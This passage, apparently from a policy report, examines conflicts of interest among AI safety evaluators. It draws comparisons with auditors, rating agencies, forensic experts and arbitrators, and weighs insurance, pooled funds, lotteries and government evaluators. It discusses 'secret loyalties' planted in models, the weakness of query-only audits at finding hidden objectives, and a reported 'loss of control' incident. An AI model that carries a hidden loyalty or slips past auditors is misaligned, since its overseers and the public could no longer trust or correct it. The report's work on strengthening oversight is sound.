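In October, before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

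Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who shares a document to help an evaluator may also be breaking a company rule, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against one person than another. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether the evaluators had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Those facts are not public.

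The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He is hardly a neutral witness, but employees can become more careful without knowing why OpenAI dismissed someone. Enron got an auditor, Carl Bass, removed from its audit when he objected to its accounts, whereas OpenAI dismissed its own employees. An evaluator who depends on insiders for leads could lose those leads even if its contract stays the same. After OpenAI announced its four assessors, Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

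### Dependence without a fee

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to do the work. According to Mother Jones, the team consisted of two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days on site and later returned twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned that the agents' judgment was much worse than a human researcher's. By deciding how much time the team had, OpenAI could limit what METR found without influencing its opinion.

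METR acknowledged in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". The free use is valuable to METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff and uses these models in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer could withdraw free access without cancelling a contract or giving a reason.

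Evaluators also care about being invited back. An audit firm that loses a client can look for another, but an evaluator shut out by a leading developer can no longer study some of the models it was set up to evaluate. Its staff would lose interesting work, its public reports would become less relevant, and donors might question the value of their funding.

Relying on donations has its own risks, because an organisation with a few large donors can be as exposed as an audit office with one large client. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. METR has more financial leeway. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6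 million in all of 2024. According to the essay, METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual circle of AI safety funders.

That circle overlaps socially with the AI companies. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant. It also describes SaferAI, which scores AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led a large early investment in Anthropic and observes its board meetings. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times.

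The essay gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on every cause since 2011, so its claim that this one source provides 30 to 40% of the field's money needs checking. The family tie and the investment are more useful facts, because they create a problem with independence in appearance whatever the percentage. Someone who already suspected Anthropic would not be very reassured by a clean report from a group with such funders, even if the funders had never contacted the group.

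Anthropic's wealth could make it harder for evaluators to stay financially independent of developers. In January 2026 its seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes. If some of that money went to AI safety groups, evaluators who refuse company fees might come to depend on donations that rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Even donations without conditions can create a conflict of interest, because recipients may feel grateful to the donor.

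Embedding evaluators in the company adds daily contact to these ties, like the contact Duncan's team had with Enron. Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of contact on advisers' valuations, but their volunteers spent only a few minutes together. The bias might still be worth accepting if embedded evaluators discover many more problems. Under DeAngelo's definition, an outside evaluator that discovers 20% of serious problems and reports 90% of those has an audit quality of 18%. An embedded evaluator that discovers 60% and reports only 60% of those has an audit quality of 36%, and would have to suppress more than 70% of its findings to do worse than the outsider. These numbers are invented, but access did make a large difference in the hidden-objective experiments.

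### A critical report with most of the evidence removed

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and included a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks, work described in an Associated Press story, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought the use of AI in the research was much of the reason. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

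This is good evidence that an evaluator can contradict a developer it depends on for access. The company was weeks away from its initial public offering, and its chief executive had just called for the whole industry to slow down. METR also had much to lose, since its embedded team had been in place for only three weeks.

It is weaker evidence about how METR would handle a finding that threatened Anthropic's business. A company that improves its products twice as fast as before may appeal to investors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The criticism of the risk report was less welcome, but it included nothing like an accusation that someone inside the company had tampered with a model.

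Readers also can't fully check the work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public must therefore rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR.

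The defence is plausible, since a recipe for faster AI research would be useful to competitors. But a developer could make the same argument about almost any important finding on an advanced model, and it also profits from secrecy. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Investors can't see the files behind an audit opinion either, but in their case a PCAOB inspector can.

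METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the hidden material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo and Transluce negotiated similar rights at OpenAI, an arrangement Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Careful readers can allow for the missing evidence, which buyers of mortgage securities before 2008 usually could not do, but people who read only the headline won't know that anything is missing.

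McCandlish said work on the November report began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the report doesn't test the embedded team's terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, whereas the embedded team has agreed only to narrowly defined redactions. METR's first report from the embedded programme will show how much narrower the redactions are in practice.

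### Four differences from auditing and credit rating

AI evaluators have far fewer possible clients than auditors or rating agencies, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. In DeAngelo's model, the risk of losing other clients keeps a large audit firm honest, but AI evaluators have few other clients to lose. An evaluator that works with two developers has only one other relationship to protect. If each relationship were worth the $31 million in the earlier example, a 5% chance of losing the other one would be an expected loss of only about $1.5 million.

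Having few clients gives evaluators some protection. Journalists closely watch the few respected evaluators, so a developer could hardly drop METR unnoticed. But public attention may fade, and it protects well-known evaluators better than new ones. Overall, having so few clients probably makes evaluators more dependent.

The lack of settled standards also mostly weakens evaluators. An auditor who wants to see a contract can cite a professional rule and tell the client that no other firm could sign without seeing it. An evaluator who asks to read a developer's Slack messages can cite only a voluntary standard or a published wish list, and another evaluator may agree to do without them. Honest evaluators are also more likely to disagree when they have no common method, and Skreta and Veldkamp expect shopping to be most profitable when evaluators disagree. Moore and colleagues found bias in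 accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle, and most questions about an AI model's intentions are similarly unsettled.

Detailed rules can be gamed. Enron built its partnerships around the 3% rule, and banks designed mortgage securities to fit the rating agencies' published criteria. A developer can't yet train a model to satisfy an official loyalty test, because no such test exists. The advantage of having no test will shrink as standards develop, and it is small compared with the benefit of an agreed minimum of access and time for evaluators.

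A secret loyalty that an evaluator misses may never come to light, whereas a bad bond eventually defaults. This difference most weakens the idea that reputation keeps evaluators honest. In the earlier example, reporting a problem paid better than hiding it only if the auditor expected at least about an 8% chance of exposure. A principal who benefits from a secret loyalty will try to keep that chance near zero. If it were 1%, the expected penalty would be $4 million, compared with $31 million of future income at stake. Without anything like a default, researchers also can't rank evaluators by their record, as they ranked Moody's and Egan-Jones.

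This applies to loyalty more than to AI safety in general. The attack on Hugging Face was a public failure that prompted an investigation and many promises. A developer could also create a partial substitute for defaults by keeping sealed copies of its models, so that later evaluators could retest them with better tools. Gujarat's re-checks worked in much the same way, but they came within weeks, while these retests might come years after the model had done its damage.

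Evaluators also face little liability. An auditor risks an SEC lawsuit or a PCAOB penalty, but the Accord contains no comparable penalty for an evaluator who writes a careless or dishonest report. In this respect evaluators are closer to the rating agencies, which defeated the Thornburg pension funds' lawsuit. In late September, NPR found no law that required outside evaluations, although lawmakers in California and elsewhere had begun to create licensing systems for evaluators.

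Low liability means an evaluator risks less by hiding a finding, but it probably also makes evaluators more candid about uncertainty. An auditor who may have to defend every word in court has good reason to use standard wording, while METR could publish its best guess about Anthropic's pace and explain why it might be wrong. A nonprofit with fewer than 50 employees could not survive a lawsuit as large as those big audit firms face, and might refuse to examine the most dangerous models if it had to risk one.

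Liability for developers would avoid that problem, and Xu and colleagues' model suggests that it would also improve accuracy more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer that expects to be sued over such incidents has a reason to want evaluators who find problems early, but it may also be more reluctant to let them write those problems down.

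## Who else could choose and pay AI auditors, and what conflicts would they have?

Making developers liable for harm would give them a reason to want candid evaluators, but they would still hire the evaluators and write their contracts. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several other arrangements, each of which would give some of the developer's powers to someone else with interests of their own.

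| Arrangement | Who would choose | Who would pay | What it would remove | What conflict it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from firms the government has approved | The developer | Unqualified auditors | Verifiers would compete to please developers |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer would choose an insurer, which would assess the risk | The developer, through premiums | The reward for understating a risk | The insurer would care only about losses it had to cover |
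| Pooled fund | The fund's managers, or still the developer | Developers together, perhaps with governments | Dependence on one developer's fee | Contributors would share an interest in mild audits |
| Lottery | Chance, among approved auditors | The developer or a fund | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Whoever approved the auditors could favour some of them |
| Government evaluator | Public officials | Taxpayers, perhaps with industry fees | Most of the developer's influence | Officials would not look for loyalty to themselves |

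### Licensed verifiers

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Fathom, a nonprofit, has written similar model legislation, in which the private regulators are called independent verification organisations. But developers would join voluntarily and get some protection from lawsuits in return.

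Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers could keep their tests current and that competition would push them to improve. They rely on licensing to keep competing verifiers honest. Fathom, welcoming a bill in Congress that adopts the model, stressed that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

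Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the credit rating agencies could also have lost government approval. The penalties for lax ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, whereas an agency that stayed out of the mortgage boom would have lost market share immediately. Scholl also points out that Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose real penalties on developers. Fathom's verifiers could do little except refuse to certify a developer, which would end their own income from it.

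A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a verifier has four equally valuable clients and will lose one if it reports a serious problem. If it keeps quiet, the government may revoke its licence, and it would then lose all four. The verifier earns more by keeping quiet unless the chance of revocation is above one in four. If revocation would take five years, the chance would have to be above about 40%, because the verifier would collect fees in the meantime (assuming a 10% discount rate and clients who would otherwise stay indefinitely). A government that had licensed only a handful of verifiers might also hesitate to close one.

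The comparison with ratings isn't exact, because US regulators recognised the agencies but set no standard that a AAA bond had to meet, while a licensed verifier would answer for whether developers met the government's standard. That accountability could work for harms that happen often. If models certified by one verifier kept giving fraudsters the same kind of help, the government would notice and could revoke that verifier's licence. But the standard in the federal bill is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Few events short of a catastrophe would clearly show that a verifier had been careless, and a secret loyalty it missed might never be discovered.

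Scholl also doubts that customers would reward strict verification. People who buy a building want it to meet a strict fire code because they don't want it to burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, because it would let the developer concentrate on features and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

### Who hires and pays under current law

The US laws and bills that deal with AI auditors have so far left the developer to choose and pay them.

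| Law or bill | Status | Who hires and pays | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026; voluntary | A developer that wants an assessment | Sets criteria for verifiers and designates them |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | The company under audit | Keeps a register of auditors and can remove them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large developers, every year | Requires the audit and limits financial ties |
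| Connecticut pilot | Enacted spring 2026 | Typically the developer | May approve up to five verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | The largest developers | Would license verifiers and could revoke licences |

CalMatters' legislative record, *SB 813* (2026), shows that the bill became Chapter 179 of California's 2026 statutes on 9 September. Its sponsor's office also announced the governor's signature in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. However, the Institute for Law and AI wrote in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bill had failed.

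The confusion probably arose because the bill changed so much. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified. CalMatters' record includes a milder version, in which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that presumption. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Verifiers may take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

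AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether a company's controls for an AI system comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), "reasonable compensation" from the audited company isn't in itself a conflict of interest. An auditor can't review its own work, or assign to the audit someone who was responsible for the matter at the company within the past year. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law bars this only while they are working on the audit, so they can take a job there as soon as it ends.

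Under the law, registered auditors also may not stop employees from telling the state attorney general that the auditor is breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so. This protection is meant to bring out the kind of information Carl Bass had at Andersen, where he raised his objections only with colleagues. It might not have covered him, though, because an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the auditor has broken the law, and Bass was disputing how to apply accounting rules.

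Illinois goes further by requiring audits, unlike the otherwise similar laws in California and New York (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must hire an auditor each year and may rehire a previous one. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that neither party may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee, which can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the documents the developer must publish, but the developer can impose its own security and confidentiality rules, according to Wilson Sonsini. The public sees only a "high-level summary", which the developer publishes within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

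The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including its requirement to have a safety framework. An auditor could therefore accurately give a clean report to a developer whose framework never mentions secret loyalties, even though they are the worst risk.

In Connecticut, certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to committee in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to BillTrack50, it would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. It might therefore displace Illinois's requirement before the first audit.

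Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's auditor laws, knows that they leave the main conflict in place. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, she says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A rule against fees that depend on results does not address that worry.

### Insurers

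The Institute for Law and AI proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion in damages and its inspectors put the chance of a full claim at 3% a year. To break even, the insurer must charge at least $30 million a year. If it pretends the chance is 1% and charges $10 million to win the customer, it should expect to lose $20 million a year. A verifier that doesn't cover the damages would lose nothing from the same false estimate unless someone caught it.

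Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, but a lenient insurer would lose its own money, which is an advantage over licensing. Insurers have also paid for honest tests before, when they funded Underwriters Laboratories.

The 2008 crisis is a reason not to expect too much of insurers. AIG and the other guarantors misjudged mortgage securities badly even with their own money at stake. They at least had records of ordinary mortgage defaults to work from, while an insurer of advanced AI would have almost no history of large losses. Also, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, one that covers $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

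The bigger limit is that insurers would have little reason to look for secret loyalties that could help someone seize power. Suppose a developer's chief executive used a secretly loyal model to take control of a government. To collect anything, the victims would have to sue, prove what the model had done and win in courts that the new ruler might control. The insurer could therefore expect to pay very little, and it might well exclude such an event anyway, as insurers commonly exclude war. Insurers could be more useful against commercial loyalties, such as a model that steers customers towards one supplier, because the supplier's competitors could sue and win.

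An insurer that found a fault would want the developer to fix it but might not want the public to know, because publishing the fault could bring claims that the insurer would have to pay. Compulsory insurance could therefore make models safer but leave outsiders knowing less about them, unless the law also required insurers to publish what they found.

### A pooled fund

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. Her proposal draws on the experience of rating shopping. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

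Cost should not be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and the most thorough several million dollars a year. A fund paying $5 million a year for each of six developers would need $30 million a year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year through its agreement with Accenture alone.

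Keeping the contributors from influencing the fund would be harder. If six developers paid equal shares, any one could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the budget. If they paid in proportion to revenue, the largest might supply a third or more. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would prevent developers from withdrawing their money, but a government that contributed to the fund could cut its budget, as the SEC has cut the PCAOB's.

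Developers would also have interests in common. If a board of contributors managed the fund and had to decide whether a standard evaluation should last one week or four, it might choose one week without any developer asking for special treatment, because every contributor would save time and staff costs. Pooling money removes a developer's individual influence over its own evaluator, but developers could still weaken evaluations together.

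A fund does little unless its managers choose the evaluators as well as pay them, as Duflo and colleagues argued about Gujarat. A fund could hire METR, but only a law, or a contract the developer couldn't easily leave, could make the developer open its systems to METR.

### Assignment by lottery

Random assignment, which Duflo and colleagues used in Gujarat, takes the choice away from the developer. Suppose one of four qualified evaluators is lenient. A developer free to choose could hire the lenient one every year. Under an annual lottery, the developer would get that evaluator one year in four on average, and the chance of getting it three years running would be below 2%. If each assignment lasted three years, the chance of having the lenient evaluator for all three would be 25%. But evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, so shorter assignments would probably mean shallower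 work.

Scholl objects that a lottery would destroy the competition that is supposed to make licensed verifiers improve, because a verifier that gets the same amount of work whatever it does has no commercial reason to invest in better tests. Without a lottery, he expects verifiers to enforce the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and cost, so he thinks the model fails either way.

This argument is strong against combining a simple lottery with regulatory markets but weaker against lotteries in general. Evaluators could compete to satisfy whoever runs the lottery instead of the developer. Much as Gujarat paid auditors for accuracy, an AI lottery could give better evaluators a higher chance of being drawn.

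This would require measuring which evaluators are better. A regulator could plant hidden objectives in test models, as Anthropic's researchers did in their auditing game, and record who found them. If one evaluator found 14 of 20 and another found six, the first could get 70% of the draws between them. Such scores would reward skill at finding faults that someone had thought to plant, and a real conspirator might hide a loyalty better or differently. Still, even a rough measure would give evaluators a reason to improve without encouraging them to please developers.

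The small number of qualified evaluators is a more immediate problem. Accenture sells services built on Anthropic's models, so a fair lottery would have to leave it out of the draw for Anthropic. Excluding METR from every draw because it uses developers' products for free would remove one of the most experienced evaluators. If two of four candidates were excluded, the developer would know that its auditor would be one of the remaining two. Whoever decided which evaluators were qualified would then hold much of the power that the lottery took from the developer.

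### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for fees or contracts and can have a legal right to see the model. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes in high-risk US industries to see when governments do the work themselves. Public bodies were more involved when failures could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees the auditors.

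Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit governance and security and run tests that only require querying the model. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, funded by a mix of public money and industry fees. Their study describes what governments do but doesn't measure how well it works, so it gives stronger evidence that public testing is practical than that it is more accurate.

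A government evaluator has a conflict of interest when it checks models for secret loyalties to the government. Every US institution now in a position to evaluate advanced models belongs to the executive branch, and Dillingham and colleagues argue that this branch has no reason to look for a model that favours it.

The executive branch also has ways to pressure developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Department of Commerce controls export licences for chips, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues argue that a company might bias its model without being ordered to, in the hope of quicker approval or a better contract, so there would be no record of an instruction. The FRONTIER Act would increase this pressure by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic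 risk. There are good safety reasons for that power, but a developer might also fear its misuse.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a technical team, either inside one of its existing agencies or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. The team would have legal authority to test the models used in government and the commercial models most offices use. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. The president could not dismiss the evaluators.

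But an evaluator that depends on Congress for its budget has little reason to check whether a model is loyal to congressional leaders, because Congress can end it by withdrawing its funding, as it did with the original Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The executive agencies would have a motive to catch a model that favoured Congress, and the two branches could watch each other. That protection would weaken whenever one party controlled both, since the leaders of Congress might not welcome evidence against a president of their own party.

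Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to test the commercial models, which many officials also use. This would cost little, and a company that later shut evaluators out would attract more attention if outside testing were already normal. But it is a much weaker way of finding loyalties, since auditors who could only query the models did badly in both Anthropic's experiments and Lamerton and Roger's. Dillingham and colleagues hope that a company under pressure could reply that evaluators would detect any hidden objective, but on present evidence an informed official would not believe it.

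### Safeguards if developers keep paying

None of the laws now in force requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, so the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend may matter more in the next few years than any alternative to developer payment. They think banning fees tied to results is not enough, and they want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, before the industry grows much further.

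Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the point at which independence is in doubt. An auditor with equal fees from six developers would get about 17% from each, and it would need eleven such clients to fall below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could earn money elsewhere. But consulting for the same developers would put an auditor in Andersen's position at Enron, so they also call for strict separation between auditing and consulting.

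The shortage of experts also means accepting some conflicts of interest. Many people who understand advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. A recent former employee could work on a narrow technical task without leading the audit. The lead auditor should probably also sign the findings by name, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

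Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. This is stronger than the rights Apollo and Transluce obtained at OpenAI, which let them report a refusal but not treat it as evidence against the company. An auditor who drew adverse conclusions when others didn't might lose the client. Drawing them would be easier if a public body punished auditors who failed to. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit version of the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government approving its standards.

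The two highest of their four assurance levels rule out payment by the developer. The third level requires funding from another source and assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The fourth, which would be needed if the developer's own leaders had planted a loyalty in the model, requires several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, so that one timid or compromised team could not decide the result.

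## How do experts behave when each side appoints its own?

Choosing several audit teams independently guards against one bad choice, but somebody still has to choose them. Courts avoid having to find a neutral chooser by letting each side hire its own expert. Experiments suggest that these experts favour their own side, often without noticing, and people with political party ties show a similar bias when they rate bonds or audit local governments. Opposing biases might still cancel out, depending largely on whether each expert files a separate report, as in court, or all of them must agree on one, as an audit team normally does.

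### Experts who thought they had a side

US courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely an offender is to reoffend. The prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert, and the two tend to score the same offender differently on the same test, each favouring the side that hired them. Lawyers may be picking experts who already lean their way, which is a selection effect. Or experts may drift towards whoever hired them, which Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call an allegiance effect. Researchers can't separate the two effects using records of real cases.

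*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes an experiment by Murrie, Boccaccini and two colleagues. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the files of four offenders on two standard risk tests. They led some, chosen at random, to believe that they were consulting for the prosecution, and the others that they were consulting for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that each expert was paid $400 and had a 15-minute talk from a lawyer.

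Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison gave a higher score than about four in five defence experts. Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the gap must have come from their belief about who had hired them, rather than from each side choosing sympathetic experts.

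The bias was larger on the test that left more to the expert's judgment. Pacific Standard reports a gap of about three points on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits that experts rate. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which adds up points for recorded facts such as earlier convictions. A loyalty audit also relies on judgment, so it would be closer to the PCL-R.

A fixed test does not remove the problem entirely, because an expert can still choose how to present the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts who assess sexual offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting a Static-99R score that conveyed the lowest possible risk. Similarly, an AI auditor could describe a model that favours a politician in 2% of test conversations as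 "98% neutral" or as "favours one politician in thousands of conversations a day".

Not every expert in Murrie and colleagues' experiment was biased toward the side that hired them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Follow-up surveys found that the experts knew about this bias in general but often thought themselves immune. A side would therefore have trouble finding fair-minded experts by asking them whether they could be fair.

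In real cases selection probably widens the gap, and experts do some of the selecting. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose capital cases they would accept:

| Would accept work from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, defence or court | 140 | 3.3 |
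| Nobody | 42 | 2.7 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.2 |
| Defence, or defence and court | 18 | 2.0 |
| Prosecution, or prosecution and court | 0 | – |

The strongest opponents of the death penalty tended to work only for the defence or to stay out. Psychologists who would work for anyone were somewhat more favourable to it, so a court that heard only from willing experts would hear from an unrepresentative group. Most of the 962 psychologists Neal wrote to did not reply, and it is easier to say one would refuse a case than to refuse it. Even so, a rival-faction audit team would probably be unrepresentative for the same reason, because the AI researchers who most dislike a politician would be keen to serve and those who dislike partisan work would decline.

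Training experts to consider other explanations has not worked well as a remedy. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of an alleged case of child sexual abuse. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had retained them. Half had to use a method designed for intelligence analysts, which uses a table to compare every piece of evidence with every explanation. The participants' side made no significant difference to how credible they found the child's statement. But those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the statement than those working for the alleged victim, and the method did not reduce this difference.

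The result is a reason not to treat allegiance as inevitable, since allegiance affected how people weighed the evidence but did not measurably change their verdict. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing sides did not produce allegiance. But more than half of the participants in their own study were students, and the sample was only large enough to give a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The participants also earned a voucher worth a few euros and never met a lawyer.

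*A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* recommends making experts independent of the parties, either by giving them a duty to the court or by using impartial scientific panels. Someone with no stake in the outcome would have to pay, and US courts currently can't afford to. The same obstacle leads companies to pay their own auditors.

### Arbitrators whom the parties choose

In international arbitration, opposing sides choose some of the people who decide the case. For example, a foreign investor with a claim against a government usually takes it to a private tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side names one, and the third presides. The three issue a single decision, but a member who disagrees may publish a separate opinion.

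Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, counted who wrote separate opinions in investment cases. As he restates the finding in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015), every separate opinion by a party-appointed arbitrator was written by the losing party's appointee. Brower, in *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*, a speech attacking van den Berg's conclusions, says the count covered 150 published decisions, of which 34 had a dissent.

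The 100% figure looks worse than it is, because an arbitrator whose side has won rarely has much to object to. A more informative measure is how often the losing side's arbitrator accepted the result. Nobody dissented in 116 of the 150 decisions, or 77%. Some of those cases may have had a single arbitrator or no clear loser, but arbitrators seem to have usually signed decisions against the party that appointed them. Either the evidence persuaded them or they signed in exchange for a concession, such as lower damages. Outsiders can't tell which, because tribunals deliberate in private.

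Van den Berg's count also can't show why the loser's arbitrator dissents, since parties tend to name someone who already sees such disputes their way. Puig and Strezhnev therefore ran an experiment, which Puig described in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016). They told some practising arbitrators, chosen at random, that one party had appointed them, and gave the others a blind appointment, in which they didn't know which party had chosen them. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) reports that arbitrators favoured the party that appointed them. The participants were answering a survey about a hypothetical case, with no colleagues to argue with and no reputation at risk, so the size of the effect in real tribunals is uncertain.

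Blind appointment would remove this kind of bias, but a party could still quietly choose someone sympathetic. Blind appointment would also be of little use for a rival-faction audit team, because a politician's nominee would almost certainly know who had nominated him. The public would need to know as well, since the team's credibility depends on each side having someone on it.

Several leading arbitrators want to end party appointment. According to *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator* (2023), Jan Paulsson calls it an "unprincipled tradition" that creates a moral hazard. Brower replies that arbitration's legitimacy depends on the parties' close involvement in choosing the arbitrators. Both could be right, since a loser may accept a decision more readily after helping to choose the tribunal, even if the arbitrator it appointed was biased. Brower's argument is about whether arbitrators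 appear independent, while Puig and Strezhnev's evidence is about whether they actually are.

### Rating analysts and the party in power

Many credit rating analysts belong to a political party, though they don't represent it in their work. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2018), in *Partisan Professionals*, matched 557 analysts at Moody's, S&P and Fitch to voter registration records and found that about 39% were Democrats, 34% were Republicans and most of the rest had no party. They then compared analysts rating the same company in the same quarter between 2000 and 2018, so differences between companies can't explain differences in how the analysts changed their ratings.

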